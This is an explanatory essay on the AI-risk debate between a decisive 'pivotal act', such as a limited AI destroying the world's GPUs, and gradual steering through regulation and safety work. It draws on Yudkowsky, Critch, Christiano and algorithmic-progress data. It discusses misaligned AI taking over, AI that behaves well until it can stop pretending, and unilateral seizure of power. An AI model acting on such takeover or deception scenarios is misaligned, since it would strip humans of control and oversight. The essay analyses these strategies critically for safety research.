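# Pivotal acts and gradual steering: can AI risk be managed without a decisive intervention?

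## The two strategies and the terms of the debate

Pivotal acts and gradual steering are two proposed strategies for getting humanity safely through the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence. A pivotal act, as most people in the debate use the term, is a decisive step that stops everyone else from building an AI system capable of destroying the world. Gradual steering is the attempt to reduce the danger through many smaller measures, such as regulation, agreements between developers, safety practices inside companies and better technical tools, none of which would be enough alone. The debate began among a fairly small circle of AI safety researchers, much of it on the forum LessWrong. It now concerns governments too, because some researchers who once looked to an AI project for the decisive step now look to states instead.

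### The danger and the goal

Both strategies assume that AI is heading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Developers train such a system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Training automatically adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until its behaviour scores well on some measure, but a network can score well while pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. Researchers call such AI misaligned. Misalignment may be a nuisance in a chatbot, but in a system that outdoes people at science, engineering and strategy, it could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

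If one company builds an aligned AGI, its rivals can still build misaligned ones. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that people are safe only if no one can ever build an unaligned powerful AI. A technical success by one careful team therefore doesn't end the discussion.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, uses the phrase "acute risk period" for the time in which somebody could destroy the world with AI soon after learning how to build it. *Acute Risk Period*, a LessWrong wiki entry, defines it more broadly as any time in which destroying all of civilisation is possible, including by nuclear war. On that definition, the period lasts until humanity has matured and spread across the stars. An effective worldwide ban on dangerous AI would end the period in MIRI's sense but not in the wiki's. The dispute over pivotal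 acts concerns MIRI's sense.

Existential security should follow the acute risk period. The term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which describes a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Aird (2020) explains in *What is existential security?* that the yearly risk need not be zero, but it must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable, because even a small constant risk makes a catastrophe almost certain given enough time.

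A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* in every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1 percent, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and roughly 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. A measure that halves *p* once and for all improves the thousand-year figure to 61 percent, but the ten-thousand-year figure is still under 1 percent. If *p* instead starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 percent. (Strictly, a falling risk is not enough either. It has to fall fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. A risk that merely halves each time the elapsed time doubles will still catch up with everyone in the end.)

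Both strategies need the same end state but differ on how to reach it. A decisive act is supposed to push the risk from AI down in one move and hold it there. Gradual steering needs a long series of improvements, each arriving before the earlier ones stop working. Even people who favour a decisive act expect slow work afterwards. In MIRI's planning, the end of the acute risk period opens a "stable period" in which nobody can destroy the world with AGI and humanity can take its time deciding what it wants from the long-run future. Ord's scheme is similar. *Existential security*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, divides his first stage into reducing the most pressing risks and then virtually eliminating all future ones. Ord calls these two parts preserving and protecting humanity's potential, and *What is existential security* quotes him on the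 second, which consists of building lasting safeguards. A pivotal act that delayed the danger by ten years but left no safeguards behind would accomplish only the first part.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, coined the term "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a site he used to explain alignment theory, defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". After that long, little that people ordinarily call important would still matter beyond whether humanity survived and kept control of its future. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would be a great achievement but not a pivotal act, because it would not change who can build a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, or how likely somebody is to do it.

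Yudkowsky also marked the term as "guarded", his word for a definition that people will be tempted to stretch. For example, a researcher seeking an AI safety grant from a funder worried about extinction might want to write about self-driving trucks and unemployment, because he knows he can finish that paper. He can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Even if every link holds, the paper would have only a small effect on an outcome with many other causes. Arbital treats this as a sign that the argument is strained. The same goes for an AI that can only certify proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It would help mathematics, which might help alignment, but the world would be in as much danger as before unless somebody found a use for those proofs that nobody has yet thought of.

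The article's best-known illustration is a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are disastrous ones, and the other cards are lesser events or inventions. The dealer deals until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game.

Suppose a red ace stands for a good outcome from AGI and a black ace for a bad one. In a shuffled deck with *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*), regardless of how many other cards there are or how fast they are dealt. A card that slows the dealing by 1 percent is therefore not pivotal. Saying that companies will build voice assistants first does not answer the worry about AGI, because a voice assistant is just another non-ace. A card that changes the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, even though the game continues after it. One that changes them from 50 to 51 percent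 is "highly desirable" but not pivotal. Arbital classes a joker that stops any ace from ever appearing as astronomically significant but does not call it good, presumably because it removes the red aces along with the black.

An act can be pivotal without fully solving the problem. The article's example is a limited AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies would still have to solve alignment, and they could fail. But they would have ten thousand years of working time in one calendar year, instead of competing with the rest of the world on equal terms.

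People often use "pivotal act" for anything that postpones AGI by a few years or decades. Under the strict definition, a delay that only postpones the outcome doesn't qualify. It has to be paired with a way of using the time. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan exists that will certainly succeed provided humanity survives another six years.

Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case. The article doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that such a government might halt dangerous development only for as long as it lasted. The underlying danger would remain, and the outcome would depend on whether the regime held and what people did with the time. Much of the present argument is about proposals close to this borderline, above all an international halt on frontier AI development.

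The comparison leaves open whether many small cards could have the same effect as one pivotal card. Eighty cards that each raised the share of red aces by one percentage point would take it from 10 to 90 percent, as the single pivotal card does, yet none of them would be pivotal. The definition doesn't settle whether eighty such cards exist, or whether anybody could play them before an ace turns up. It works well enough for Yudkowsky's purpose, which was to impose discipline on the choice of research, but it would be circular to use it as proof that only single large moves can save the world.

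Yudkowsky originally used "pivotal" for any event that would decide the long-run future, for good or ill, including a misaligned AI taking over the universe. This caused confusion because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, so answers to "how hard are pivotal acts?" varied widely depending on whether the speaker was counting both. In November 2021 he agreed to a revision of the article. "Pivotal act" now refers only to the good events, "existential catastrophe" to the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" to both.

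Everyday use is looser still. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an introductory explainer from AISafety.info, gives the typical meaning as a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that greatly reduces the risk, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. The explainer adds that people sometimes apply the phrase to a human attack on a single AI laboratory, but that Yudkowsky intended an act that involves powerful AI. However, his own article lists raising human intelligence well beyond the present maximum as a candidate, without mentioning AI as the means, and its definition does not contain the word "unilateral". Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, complains that many people take the term to mean a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI, when it means something more specific.

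A pivotal act is easily confused with a decisive strategic advantage, because many of the proposed acts would require one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in power large enough to impose one's will on the rest of the world, and a pivotal act is one possible use of that lead. A company whose AI could disable every rival's computers would have a decisive strategic advantage even if it never disabled any, and a misaligned AI could have one over all of humanity. Enhancing human intelligence, however, requires no power over rivals. Whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A six-month lead could be decisive if takeoff lasts weeks, but may matter little if it lasts decades.

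### Gradual steering and the price of each strategy

Gradual steering has never been defined as precisely as pivotal acts. The label appears in *Any further work on AI safety success stories*, an EA Forum question about how to judge non-technical proposals systematically. The post contrasts "pivotal act" with "gradual steering", describes this as oversimplified, and treats the two as positions on a spectrum. Typical proposals towards the gradual end are better communication between AI laboratories and progress in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

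The usual case for gradual measures is that they are unlikely to do harm. Better interpretability would help somewhat in many possible futures, but it is harder to argue that it would save the world in any particular one. Decisive acts, such as letting a friendly-seeming AI take charge of the planet or establishing a stable global dictatorship, would clearly have an enormous effect, but either of these could itself be the catastrophe. Large unilateral steps also encourage races and are subject to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If twenty groups could each take a drastic step and each relies on its own estimate of the benefits, the group that goes ahead will tend to be the one that has overestimated them most.

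An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 50 percent. A decisive act would raise it to 95 percent if it worked, cut it to 10 percent if it backfired, and otherwise change nothing. If success and backfire each have a probability of 30 percent, the expected gain is 0.3 × 45 − 0.3 × 40, or 1.5 percentage points. If the probability of backfire rises to 40 percent, the act lowers the expected chance of survival by 2.5 points. Ten modest measures worth one point each would do much better, provided that their effects add up and last. Someone who thinks the chance starts at 2 percent, and that no number of modest measures will raise it much, will do the same calculation and reach the opposite conclusion.

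In practice the two strategies also overlap. Power over AI is spread across many companies and countries, so nearly every plausible route to existential security involves thousands of people acting over many years, including the routes that include a dramatic moment. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the researcher Andrew Critch, allows for this overlap by asking how a change as large as the one others want from a single act could come from many acts by many people and institutions.

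### Necessary, likely or desirable

The most common mistake in arguments about pivotal acts is to answer one of three questions with evidence about another. The first is whether a decisive act is necessary, or whether some path to existential security exists without one. The second is which path is likely by default, which requires forecasting what companies and governments will do if nobody changes their course. The third is which path is desirable, given the risks of attempting it and the kind of world it would leave behind.

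People can combine the answers in different ways. One can believe that only a decisive act would suffice and still oppose planning one, on the grounds that a botched attempt would be worse than the alternative. One can also think decisive acts unnecessary but expect one anyway, because some government with a lead will use it. But the answers constrain each other, as *Any further work on AI safety success stories* illustrates with its author's own proposal. A plan to persuade AI laboratories to cooperate makes little sense if its proposer is convinced that humanity will never manage cooperative regulation.

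Both sides have tended to agree that AI laboratories do not seem to be pursuing a decisive act. Critch wrote in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that successful laboratories do not seem to espouse that philosophy, and *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* likewise says they are apparently not planning such an act. These are outsiders' impressions, and a company with such a plan would have every reason to keep it secret. Nor would the absence of such plans mean that gradual steering will succeed by default. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts human extinction by default unless governments halt development.

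Yudkowsky, MIRI's president Nate Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger hold that something decisive has to end the acute risk period, because otherwise somebody will eventually build an AI that kills everyone. Since 2023, MIRI has put more of its hope in governments than in an AI project acting alone. Critch, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jan Kulveit, who studies AI and complex systems in Prague, think that many contributions can add up to safety without any single pivotal act. Critch adds that the intention to carry out such an act is itself harmful. The two sides agree on some points. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that no act weak enough to be safe could stop all other AGI projects.

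## The argument that a decisive act is necessary

Yudkowsky's best-known case for a pivotal act appears in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe that he published in June 2022. Most of the list explains why he thinks alignment is so hard. Points 4 to 7 concern what everyone else will do after one developer has succeeded, and they ought to trouble even a reader who is more hopeful about alignment than he is. As premises and a conclusion, they come to this:

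1. Once the leading developer can build an AI that could destroy the world, weaker developers will soon be able to do the same, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them.
2. If all the powerful developers hold back together, they only postpone the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely across the whole Earth.
3. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop anybody else from building a dangerous one.
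4. So while only one developer or a few have AGI, one of them must use an aligned system to do some single very large thing that keeps everyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

Yudkowsky expects five other developers to have the ability two years after the leader. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, he had put the window at three months to two years, and that was his best case. His stock example of the careless rival was Facebook's AI laboratory. A careful company could restrict its own AI to harmless tasks, but Facebook would still destroy the world six months later. (A sponge, he points out, is also very safe.)

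The argument also depends on two assumptions that the four steps do not mention. The first is that at least one of the later developers will build a lethal system and fail to align it. The second is that people with aligned AI will be unable to stop that system once it is running. The first becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer independently ran a 10 percent risk per year, the yearly risk of at least one such failure would be 10 percent with one developer, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty. The true increase would probably be smaller, because developers copy one another's safety methods and their risks are therefore not independent. The second assumption is harder to assess, and Christiano and Bensinger have debated it.

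### How fast the ability spreads

Researchers can test the claim that the ability spreads by measuring algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. The usual estimate used to be about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that nearly agree. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at threefold. However, *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, not of training them. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall was about threefold when it counted only open models, to remove the effects of competition, and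 adjusted for the falling price of hardware.

More recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and estimated how much of the rise came from better algorithms. Their model is *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *C* is a system's capability, *F* is the compute used to train it, *k* is the gain in capability for each unit increase in log *F*, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

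The plausible range is very wide, from 1 (no progress) to 50, mainly because the three generations give different values of *k*. Llama 2 implies about fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to discard it.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter of February 2026, Anson Ho collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is now tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls, which is the quantity that matters for Yudkowsky's premise. One way of averaging the data gives sixtyfold and another sixteenfold.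 The author expects about twentyfold for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Small differences in how fast training costs fall each year have large effects after a few years. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost of the same capability falls threefold a year, it will cost about $12 million after four years, which many companies could afford. At sixfold a year it will cost about $0.8 million, which some individuals could afford. At twofold it would still cost $62 million, while at fiftyfold it would cost $160, which isn't believable. A steady fall of several times a year would soon make the capability affordable to many more people, but this calculation can't establish in which year.

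The argument also depends on the starting price, and nobody knows what the first AI able to destroy the world will cost. If it costs $100 billion, a sixfold annual drop would bring the price down to $77 million in four years, but a threefold annual drop would bring it down only to $1.2 billion, which few builders could afford.

The example leaves out several things, most of which make it harder for the followers. Cheaper chips would help them, and the calculation holds the price of a given amount of computing constant. But a developer has to pay for more than a training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor". Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A company that can barely afford one final run may not be able to afford the experiments it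 needs to learn how to do that run well.

Some algorithmic gains are also much larger for developers with a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at a very small training scale (10^15 operations) and 26 times more efficient at thirty times that scale. If most progress is of this kind, an average sixfold gain at the frontier overstates the gain for developers with little compute. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the estimates for large models extend the trend by five orders of magnitude.

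Better data may explain much of the rest, including data that stronger models generate. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But if the leaders jointly refrained from building AGI, the followers would have no AGI to imitate and probably less published research to use. The leaders' restraint would therefore slow the followers too, and today's pace of catching up may be a poor guide to how long it would delay AGI. Yudkowsky could accept this and still say that the delay would eventually end.

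*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two consequences of better algorithms. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets every developer reach a higher level with the compute they already have. The developer that spends the most on compute therefore tends to discover a dangerous capability first, and has more advanced capabilities by the time smaller developers reach it.

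According to figures from Ho and colleagues, frontier capability grew by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better algorithms alone would give a developer with fixed compute about 0.3 units a year. If that developer started level with the frontier, it would fall about five and a half months further behind each year. After four years it would be nearly two years behind, but it would also have gained 1.2 units, which is more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

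This gain matters more to Yudkowsky's argument than the growing lag, because an AI that could kill everybody is still dangerous even if somebody else has a better one. The lead helps only if the leader uses it to carry out a decisive act or to build a defence.

Actual lags are currently rather short. Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have the higher estimated score. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

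Two models from the same dataset illustrate this catching up. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch estimates that it used about an eleventh as much training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take about sixteen months. Distillation, heavy tuning for well-known benchmarks and good engineering could each explain part of the difference.

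Epoch AI thinks its estimate of a four-month lag may well be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot practise on, and leading companies do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. It also reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

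Even twice that lag would fall well within Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years, so on present evidence the ability to build a given system spreads quickly among well-funded companies. It also spreads to everyone else when one of those companies publishes a model's weights. But this evidence comes from today's models, and a company or government that believed it had built something able to destroy the world might guard it far better than companies guard their current models.

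### Who has to do the stopping

Critch accepts that the ability will spread but rejects the conclusion. In the second part of his essay on pivotal act intentions, he sets out an argument he says he has heard from dozens of people. It holds that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch agrees with the premises, except that he would change "the first group allows" to "the world allows".

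That small change is most of his objection. If something must stop the other projects, it does not follow that the first developer must do it, or that it must do it with AGI. A company that is close to AGI will probably have built other surprising things beforehand. It can show them to neutral and influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible, and those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation. Critch is not proposing to leave everything to governments without help from the industry. He even wants humanity to have some means of shutting down hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI companies are not the ones planning to use it. (He also thinks that merely intending a pivotal act does harm, which is a separate argument.)

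Critch is right that "somebody must stop them" does not logically imply "we must stop them". But Yudkowsky's version of the argument has an extra step. In his conversation with Ngo, he said that if people could end the danger without superhuman AI, they could do it now, and that he knew of nothing they could do. On that view, the outsiders in Critch's story lack the means to end the danger, however convinced they are.

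The extra step is weaker than it looks, because what people can do depends partly on what they are willing to do. For example, no technical obstacle prevents governments from restricting the sale of advanced chips. They would have to want to, and a frightening demonstration might persuade them. One commenter on Critch's essay compared this with COVID-19. A shock can change officials' priorities even though it does not make them smarter, and someone who had prepared factories and trial designs beforehand would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly.

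Another commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who talk about pivotal acts, the commenter wrote, imagine a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction from AGI and most other organisations do not. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations does little good if they cannot make the United Nations care. The commenter denied that anyone was committing a fallacy. In the commenter's view, advocates of unilateral acts are just much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions, and most people who expect persuasion to work do not want a unilateral act.

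This seems the right diagnosis, but advocates of a pivotal act must meet the same demand. Having the first laboratory build an aligned AGI and use it to stop everyone else isn't a plan either, unless somebody knows how to align the AGI, and *AGI Ruin* is largely a list of reasons to think that nobody does. This proposal is therefore missing a technical step, while the missing step in gradual steering is political.

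The commenter who brought up COVID-19 described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and someone with unlimited political power would need no technical ability. Neither person is likely to exist, so any realistic strategy needs some of both. A laboratory that can persuade governments to give it two more years can finish the job with a less powerful AI, while one with a very capable and trustworthy AI has less persuading to do. MIRI has shifted towards the political side of this trade-off since 2023 by turning to governments. It still holds that something decisive must happen, but it has given up much of its claim about who must do it.

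### Whether equally strong aligned AI would be enough

Christiano objects to the argument on different grounds. Suppose alignment were competitive, meaning that developers could build aligned AI that works about as well as unaligned AI. People would use it to run factories, write software and manage armed forces, and they could expect to hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. The same systems would help with further alignment research, enforcing agreements between laboratories and spotting new technological risks. Christiano thinks researchers should work toward competitive alignment from day to day instead of trying to explain how their AI will carry out a particular pivotal act.

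Bensinger replied that competitiveness is not the main issue. In his view, even if people could build aligned systems as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after AGI was invented, they would still have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die. He argued that equal strength doesn't help when attackers have the advantage, and that anyone who did nothing radical would be relying on every misaligned system happening not to find a way to kill all humans.

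Christiano objected to the phrase "just happening", because one could equally say that terrorists just happen not to have found a way to kill everyone so far. The danger from new weapons grows gradually, and he expects societies to respond gradually, by developing protective technology, adopting laws and treaties that limit access to particular weapons, and seeking stronger general agreements where narrow ones cannot work. He thinks this may end in a strong world government, so he concedes that something very large may eventually be necessary. But he denies that it must be a single act or that people alive now must plan it. He also denies that an AI laboratory taking over the world is a likelier source of it than ordinary politics or conflict between states.

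Much of their disagreement about "eventually" is about how to measure time. Christiano argues that calendar years are the wrong measure once machines do most of the thinking, because the five years after AI transforms the economy might contain many millennia's worth of deliberation. Two more years could therefore help even if humanity has not dealt with the risk by 2045. When another participant asked what this meant, Christiano said that the AIs need only represent human interests well enough for the phrase "the AI had 100 years to think" to make sense. If they don't, in his view, alignment was never competitive and people are probably dead anyway.

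The weak point in this argument is that AI speeds up attackers too. Christiano's position, as he says, requires aligned AI to speed up the good things as fast as AI in general speeds up the dangerous ones. That is enough if defence is about as easy as attack. But if one successful attack would be an irreversible catastrophe, defenders must stop every attack. Keeping pace is then not enough, and Bensinger's conclusion becomes much more plausible. Even then, his argument supports some large change that removes the attackers' chance, but it doesn't show that one laboratory must make that change with its own AGI.

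Another participant in the exchange thought the disagreement was about takeoff. Yudkowsky thinks a single AI might rapidly gain enormous power over the rest of the world by improving itself or seizing more computers. If so, a world full of aligned but ordinary systems offers no protection unless their alignment would survive the same jump in power. According to a further comment, if powerful AIs instead arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs have already transformed, the easy opportunities for a decisive act will be gone, and even somebody who wanted to carry one out would need competitive AI.

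### When preventing accidents backfires

Some philosophers go further and argue that gradual safety work can make survival less likely. In *Automation and its Discontents*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophy of AI*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) examine such an argument from Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. These three call most current safety work "accident prevention", including technical methods such as training a model on human ratings of its answers and laws such as the EU's AI Act. This approach is attractive because people keep the benefits of AI, and what they learn from preventing small accidents should help them prevent large ones.

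But small accidents may also persuade the public to support a ban. Safety work that makes accidents rarer and milder removes these warnings, and a complacent public will not stop the research. If humanity can survive only with a ban, accident prevention could increase the danger. Sterri and Skjelbred also mention a simpler worry. The methods that made chatbots reliable helped make them commercially successful, which may have sped up the whole field.

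Invented numbers can illustrate how strong the effect would have to be. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 80 percent with a ban and 40 percent without one, and a ban has a 40 percent chance of happening. The overall chance of survival is then 56 percent. If safety work raises the chance of surviving without a ban to 50 percent, it does net harm only if it also cuts the chance of a ban by more than half. That could happen, but nobody has measured such an effect. The argument also applies only if a ban is necessary, so it can't serve as evidence that one is.

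Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest letting accidents happen and using them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for a distant goal that may never come about and may not be necessary. They also doubt that the plan would work, because companies can explain away a small accident as a fixable fault, and a near-extinction may come too late to be useful. There may also be no warning if a dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

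Sterri and Skjelbred's own alternative is to use the anger that rapid automation will cause. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and labour movements have members in many countries. In the short run, this might even mean opposing policies that soften the blow, because workers who lose their jobs slowly may blame themselves and never organise. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the approach is ethically dubious, that unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI, and that dangerous systems might arrive before the layoffs. They also worry about credibility, since nobody will follow a campaign against job losses if its leaders helped to cause them. The safety movement would have to split into one group that speeds up automation and another that organises the backlash, and the second group's allies could not know about the first.

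## The acts that have been proposed and what each would require

Most of the proposed acts depend on an AI built for the purpose. Arbital calls it a limited Task AGI, meaning a general AI that carries out particular jobs for its operators instead of running the world on its own judgement. Its designers need to find an act that would end the danger and is limited enough that an AI built to do only that would be much safer. Google Maps is safe, but it can't stop anybody from building a misaligned superintelligence. The jobs that would stop them seem to need general intelligence, and it is hard to say in advance what an AI must avoid damaging while it does them.

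### Disabling the world's AI hardware

Yudkowsky's stock example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run large models. He does not advocate this. He thinks every act that would work is too extreme for ordinary political discussion, so he picked one he could honestly disown if somebody objected. He describes it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. He has also said that he has a different act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not say what it was, so nobody else can check whether it is any better.

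In the example, the AI invents microscopic machines that spread across the Earth, find the chips and ruin them. The AI would have to be far better at engineering than people are, and aligned well enough that the machines left people, bacteria and vital infrastructure alone in countless situations no designer had foreseen. Yudkowsky considers this act needlessly difficult because of the alignment it requires. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks nobody is on course to build even that.

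Destroying the existing chips once would gain only the time that factories need to replace them. In Yudkowsky's fuller version, the machines also stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, and he thinks this would suspend AGI development until somebody lifted the restriction. Others in the discussion doubted it because ordinary processors can do much of the same work, chip designers could learn what the machines detect and design around it, and volunteers could pool their home computers. An AI that destroyed more kinds of computer would close these gaps, but it would also wreck the supply chains that run on them. One defender of the example answered that whoever controlled such machines could take further steps as needed. That is probably true, but it would require permanent policing rather than a single act.

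Better software would also weaken the restriction over time. Suppose a lethal AI takes 100,000 GPUs to train today and the machines permit only one. If better algorithms cut the requirement sixfold every year, one GPU would be enough after about six and a half years, or ten and a half if they cut it threefold. Progress would surely be much slower without large computers to experiment on, so the real delay could be several times longer. Even so, the act stops only the hardware, and Yudkowsky's own argument requires software progress to stop as well.

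Somebody would then have to solve alignment before the restriction failed. Unless the group behind the act exempted its own computers, its researchers would have very little hardware for testing their ideas.

### Running copies of researchers at high speed

A second proposed act uses the AI to gain thinking time, as in Arbital's example of the fifty copied researchers. The designers forbid the AI to model human minds in any detail, presumably because an AI that understands people very well could manipulate them, but it can still design and build molecular machines. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs copies of them on computers at high speed, with as few errors as possible. The AI must work out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases.

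At 10,000 times normal speed, each copy does about 27 years of thinking a day, and the fifty together do half a million person-years of work a year. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to speed, they need as much hardware as half a million copies running at normal speed. Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years would give each copy between 2,500 and 20,000 years of thinking. The act may succeed even though it does not slow any rival down.

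The copies might still fail to solve alignment, partly because the outside world would be so slow for them. An hour-long experiment would keep them waiting almost fourteen months, and a month-long training run more than 800 years. The speed-up is most valuable if people can solve alignment mainly by thinking. If they have to build systems and see what goes wrong, the copies will spend much of their extra time without new results to study.

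The common objection to this plan is that somebody is likely to build a dangerous AI before the copies exist, because computers that can run human minds at such speeds can probably run an AI of at least equal ability. A limited AI might get around this by designing special computers for the copies alone, but it would also need to be very good at neuroscience. The brain scans needed to make the copies might also give others what they need to build a misaligned AI. Arbital's list of possible existential catastrophes includes an extremely detailed brain scan that reveals the brain's algorithms and rapidly leads to a misaligned AI based on them.

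### Enhancing human intelligence

Human intelligence enhancement is the only candidate on Arbital's list that does not have to involve AGI. To qualify, it must make the best enhanced people qualitatively and significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. A very expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and is unreliable for people who are already very clever, would not count. Gene therapy that brought everyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120 would be a borderline case. It would transform society but do nothing for the smartest people, who are the most likely to solve alignment.

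Greatly increasing human intelligence would not require AI alignment, because no AI has to act on its own. People would instead have to ensure that the treatment did not change recipients' values. Recipients would at least start out with human motives, and others could talk to them and watch how they behaved after each step.

The main drawback of enhancement is that it could be very slow and does not prevent anyone from building AGI in the meantime. If the method worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would be ready for work about twenty years later. The proposal therefore needs a treaty or some other act to delay AGI for a long time, and the enhanced researchers would still have to solve alignment.

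Soares and a colleague discuss this sequence in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*. The colleague thinks extra time might let enhancement and brain copying make significant progress. Soares agrees that this is relatively hopeful but doubts that humanity would make much use of the time. His doubt seems reasonable, because a pause would not by itself fund the biological research.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). If they are right, each act that relies on superhuman AI begins with the step most likely to cause the catastrophe, which makes the difference between enhancement and the other candidates more important.

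### A limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligence

Arbital's broadest candidate is an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising. The hardware example is one version of it, but the entry leaves the method open. In what it calls the nice case, the AI does this only temporarily and causes only acceptable collateral damage. Such an AI would need to notice dangerous projects anywhere in the world and be able to stop them, including projects that were trying to hide. (Critch's "AI immune system" has a similar purpose, but many institutions would run it together.)

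The time gained lasts as long as the AI stays both effective and obedient. In that time, people would have to learn how to build an AI they could trust with the long-run future, or find another lasting safeguard.

Supporters of this plan believe that aligning an AI to a limited task is much easier than aligning it to full human values. Their usual example is an AI that puts two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells though not their molecules. No human can do that, so the AI has to be superhuman in at least one field. But it only has to produce the strawberries, stop, and not kill anybody, so its designers don't have to teach it what makes a life go well.

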